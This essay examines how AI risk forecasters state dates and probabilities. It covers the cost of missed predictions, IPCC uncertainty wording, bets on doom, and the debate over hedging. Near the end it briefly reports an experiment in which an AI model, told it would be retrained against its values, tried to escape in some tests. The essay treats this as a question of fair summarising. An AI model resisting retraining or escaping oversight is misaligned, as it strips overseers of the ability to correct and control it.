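AI risk advocates can choose how to state their dates, even though they cannot stop critics from bringing up Ehrlich. Some ways of stating a date leave them less open to criticism if it passes and nothing has happened, but these tend to make the warning duller, vaguer or harder to check.

### What a missed date costs

Suppose Ann says there is a 95% chance that AI will reach some ability by the end of 2027, and Bob says 20%. The year ends and AI has not reached it. Bob had given this outcome an 80% chance and Ann only 5%, so Ann's odds of being the better forecaster fall by a factor of 16. If the two had seemed equally likely to be the better forecaster, Ann's chance is now about 6%. If she had said 40%, her odds would have fallen by only a quarter (60%/80% = 0.75), and her chance would be about 43%.

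| Ann says | Effect on her odds if it doesn't happen | Effect if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 0.75 | × 2 |
| 66% | × 0.43 | × 3.3 |
| 95% | × 0.06 | × 4.75 |
| 99% | × 0.01 | × 4.95 |
| 100% | × 0 | × 5 |

If Ann raised her forecast from 95% to 99% for effect, she would gain almost nothing by being right and lose five times as much by being wrong. At 100%, one miss would ruin her, and Ehrlich stated his forecast as a certainty on his first page.

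This assumes that listeners remember the probability, but many remember only the year. When Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast later in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described AI 2027 as a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon "kills us all". He reported that Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, felt misled. But the scenario's main authors had never thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, and humanity survives in one of the two endings. Readers who took 2027 as a firm date will judge a miss as if the authors had given it a 95% probability. A later year in the title would have been safer, but it would probably have drawn less attention.

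According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" before 2027 had arrived, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Kokotajlo called Krishnan's posts and those of another White House official "deranged and/or dishonest".

### Ranges and probabilities

In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that didn't happen, the odds favoring them over a rival who said 20% would be multiplied by between 0.44 and 0.81, so they would keep a good deal of their credibility. But people may not notice how alarming such a forecast is. Buck Shlegeris responded to the update with a 20% estimate of disaster within a year, and Wennerberg complained that he had buried it "within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Wennerberg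 thought that protesters with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" at least made their point clearly. He also thought Evan Hubinger had mentioned a more than 10% chance of human extinction in the tone of someone sharing a fun fact about his colleagues.

A modest probability doesn't satisfy every critic either. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an October 2026 article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) attacked Hubinger's 10% along with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years. Among the alarms that he said had not come to pass, he linked to a news report on a 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction. That statement gave no date, so it could not have failed yet. Jones had a better point when he complained that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon had said little about how AI would kill everyone, because listeners have nothing to check when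 a probability comes without an explanation.

### How climate scientists state uncertainty

The IPCC has dealt with this problem for longer than AI forecasters have. Stephen Schneider, who had corrected his own early work on global cooling, co-wrote guidance on uncertainty for its authors in 2000. A later version, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), gives certain words fixed meanings. The IPCC kept those meanings in the *Summary for Policymakers* of its next assessment.

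| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Readers mostly do not interpret the IPCC's probability words as it intends. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports, asked what probability each one conveyed, and received almost 11,000 usable responses. Budescu (2016) told a meeting of the panel, in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, that people in every sample gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Among British and Australian readers, only 26% of the estimates agreed with the IPCC's definitions. He calculated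 that redrawing the ranges to match ordinary usage would raise this to about 40%. Printing the numbers beside the words also helped in every language tested.

Numbers matter even more in warnings about AI. On the IPCC's scale, Shlegeris's 20% chance of death or enslavement within a year counts as "unlikely", which is a strange word for so serious a risk. "Likely", the word that Lifland's group used for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, covers 66% to 100%. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who meant 66% loses a little more than half of their odds, while one who meant 100% loses all of them.

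Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to write down their own estimates before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They recommend giving both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. AI risk advocates could easily give both. If Hubinger had added that humanity was more likely than not to survive the decade, it would have been harder to write a headline that left out the probability.

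One IPCC rule would be much harder for AI risk advocates to accept. IPCC authors should give a probability only when they have high confidence in it. If they poorly understand the processes involved, or cannot measure them, they should describe the evidence and explain what the outcome depends on. They must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under this rule, the chance that AI will kill everyone would probably get no number. Omitting the number might be more honest than saying 20%, but nobody could score the forecast afterwards, and some readers would think there was no danger.

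Future emissions depend on what people decide, so climate scientists make projections for several scenarios. In April 2026 a group of researchers judged the highest-emission scenario implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. They also found that many low-emission scenarios no longer matched what was happening in the 2020s.

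When the IPCC seemed likely to drop its most extreme emissions scenario, President Trump responded "GOOD RIDDANCE", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, and called the projections "wrong, wrong, wrong". Carbon Brief replied in its *Factcheck* that scenarios are not predictions. That is true, but people had too often read the highest one as business as usual, as Zeke Hausfather again acknowledged in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even with official definitions and several alternatives published side by side, climate scientists could not stop people from treating a scenario as a forecast. *AI 2027* has a single timeline until its two endings diverge, so it was always likely to be read as a forecast too.

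### Tying a warning to an ability

An advocate can warn about what will happen once AI reaches some ability without predicting when it will. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a warning of this kind, and the passage of time alone cannot refute it. AI companies have used the same approach in their safety rules, which don't require them to predict when a model will reach an ability. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

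But Anthropic had not established that the model could give such help, and this kind of doubt is common. If advocates define the ability loosely, people will argue over whether AI has reached it. If they use something easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training, they may set the limit too low, as the Future Society did. A warning with no date also gives a government little reason to act this year.

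The IPCC's guidance says that when one event depends on another, authors should consider judging the two separately. This lets an advocate give a date without making the whole warning depend on it. An advocate might say there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. Together, these give a 12% chance of a catastrophe that begins this way. If 2028 ends without the superhuman researcher, listeners should trust the advocate's timing less, but they have almost no new evidence about the 20% estimate.

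### Publishing scores and corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and published the misses along with the hits. They also pointed out that a graph released with the scenario contained an error. They reported that AI's ability to complete long programming tasks had advanced at 66% of the pace shown on the graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had implied. In November 2026 they and their colleagues listed possible reasons why their newer model had underestimated progress, and said they could not reach strong conclusions about which was right.

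The Ehrlichs, by contrast, published a defence of *The Population Bomb* that admitted some mistakes but did not tally its predictions. Readers who wanted to know how often Paul had been right had to work it out themselves or rely on his critics, who collected the misses. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because *AI 2027* has so far had only small errors to admit. Its authors' honesty will be better tested if AI has not come close to automating its own research by the start of 2028.

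Some evidence suggests that admitting a mistake preserves trust, although none of it comes from forecasts of catastrophe. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme reported in 2016 that readers of a science blog thought its author more honest and well-meaning if he pointed out a flaw in his own work than if another scientist did. The same year, Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek found that people thought better of a scientist whose result had failed to replicate if that scientist accepted the failure instead of attacking the new study. Both mistakes were minor, and the readers had no political reason to enjoy them. In Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner's experiments with COVID-19 projections, however, news that projections had changed sometimes reduced trust in science. Corrections also attract attention, as Kokotajlo's did, which can hurt the forecaster. It is probably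 still better for forecasters to announce a mistake than to let a critic find it.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet forces both people to agree in advance on the date and on what counts as winning. Under the terms published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky loses if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth" when 2030 begins. Those terms are clear, but the bet reveals less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than it seems to. Because Caplan paid his $100 thirteen years in advance, he described it as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030.

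By the same calculation, Yudkowsky needed little pessimism to justify the bet. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189 by 2030. He would come out ahead on average if the chance of doom was above about 6%, since at 6% his expected repayment would be $188. The figure of one half ignores interest, so it greatly overstates the chance of doom that his bet implied.

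In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the money in less than four years implies an annual interest rate of at least 19%. Assuming the same 5% return, Colbourn would need to put the chance of doom at around 40% for the bet to pay. If he cares mostly about the money, the bet therefore shows much more pessimism than Yudkowsky's did.

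In Colbourn's earlier and larger bet, the other side paid 10,000 euros directly to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Colbourn said that showing how serious he was mattered a lot to him. People who discussed the bet pointed out that he could probably have borrowed the money more cheaply. A bet made for publicity is weaker evidence of what someone believes, though Colbourn still has to pay if he loses.

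Collecting is also difficult for the optimist, who pays first and then has to trust someone who may have spent years expecting never to repay. Colbourn looked for a way to guarantee larger bets, but heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. If he set the repayment aside as security, he would have no extra money to use in the meantime, which was the point of being paid early.

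Caplan also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met anyone who does this. This is a fair challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to Shlegeris, who by his own estimate has an 80% chance of living normally a year later and having to repay the debt.

A bet is easier to arrange when either person could collect after winning, as in Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metals. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes an agreement by the economist Bryan Caplan to pay Karnofsky, a philanthropist who worries about AI, $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the size of the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins whether the change is good or bad, and Caplan decides whether it has happened. The bet tests whether AI will be as important as Karnofsky expects, but not whether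 it will be dangerous, and it may be settled too late to help anyone prepare.

### Leaving the date out

An advocate who gives no date and no probability can never have a failed prediction. In the comparison between Ann and Bob, this person's odds would stay the same whatever happened, so the advocate could not earn trust either. Stuart Russell told Obsolete that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence", but critics still mock people like him for saying AGI is just around the corner. If an advocate gives no date, readers will supply one, and they may take it from the least careful person on the same side.

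A better way to rely less on dates is to argue for measures that make sense whether dangerous AI arrives soon or not. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has described how people made this argument before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A "short" timeline then meant ten or twenty years. According to Toner, one 2016 essay took 8,500 words to argue for a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. People who took such forecasts seriously wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build, and better protection against theft, because these could take years or decades. Toner told Obsolete that if AGI were possible any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem.

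Such measures can also win support from people who reject the short forecasts. Marcus thinks those forecasts are hype, but he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time.

But this approach works best for the least controversial measures. A worldwide pause is easier to justify if superhuman AI is a year away than if it is thirty years away, while training a new generation of researchers does little good if the danger comes next year. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that advocates plan for 2027 and admit that AI might take much longer, since a plan for 2027 would hardly differ from one for 2028. That is sensible for precautions that require little sacrifice, but before accepting larger sacrifices, people will want to know how likely the early date is, so someone will have to estimate the probability.

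### The dispute over hedging

Hastings-Woodhouse wants anyone who forecasts when AI will arrive to emphasize their uncertainty, not just acknowledge it. She also wants people who propose strict rules to explain that these guard against a possible disaster, not a certain one. She accepts that sounding confident has benefits, but thinks the risk of losing credibility outweighs them. Toner similarly worries that aggressive forecasts will make AI safety researchers look like the boy who cried wolf.

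Several readers of Hastings-Woodhouse's post disagreed. One thought it very hard to get urgent political action if everything advocates said was "hedged and emphasises uncertainty". This reader believed overconfidence would damage advocates' credibility only with technical experts, while voters and officials were "the people that matter now". Another reader put the chance of doom at about 90% and argued that this figure was worth stating because many people seemed willing to accept a 10% risk of extinction. This reader expected to be called a false prophet if humanity survived, but was "willing to take the reputation hit".

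Someone who sincerely believes 90% should say 90%, since giving a lower number would mislead people too. The comment was also right that outcomes with a one-in-ten chance are not rare. But if a forecaster says 90% and a rival says 20%, one miss cuts the odds that the forecaster is the more reliable of the two by a factor of eight, and two unrelated misses cut them by a factor of 64. Others who share the forecaster's cause may also lose some credibility, even if they never agreed with the number.

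Experts are probably not the only people who care about overconfidence. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, playing down uncertainty won support from ordinary Americans, but that support shrank once they heard about reversals. Overconfidence may still help a campaign that needs to win one vote soon, but it is a poor choice for people who expect to give warnings for years. In LeClerc's experiment with icy roads, people made better decisions when they saw the probability, so being open about uncertainty need not stop people from acting.

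The readers also argued over a real Twitter post about an AI experiment. Researchers had told an AI model that they would retrain it in a way that conflicted with its values, and in some tests it tried to escape. A popular account that warns about AI reported this as a clear sign that "you and everyone you love might be dead soon". One of the researchers objected that the post implied they had caught the model trying to escape outside an experiment. Another reader considered it a fair summary because it quoted the researcher and linked to the original. A summary can leave out a lot, but it should say whether the researchers deliberately set up the situation, because that makes a large difference to how worried a reader should be.

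In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by announcing that AGI was near. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the American government that it could not do without the technology. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the technology's use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considered weak. Marcus also feared that people would ignore the warnings when real AGI arrived.

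Part of his case was that the forecasts were badly wrong. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", and that he saw no sign of AI outcompeting human scientists. AI has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so that part of his case now looks weak. His claim about the effect on governments could still be true, because even an accurate forecast of a powerful technology can make officials want to get it first. But he offered little evidence that the warnings persuaded them. Companies were making even grander promises about AI, and the armed forces could see what it could do.
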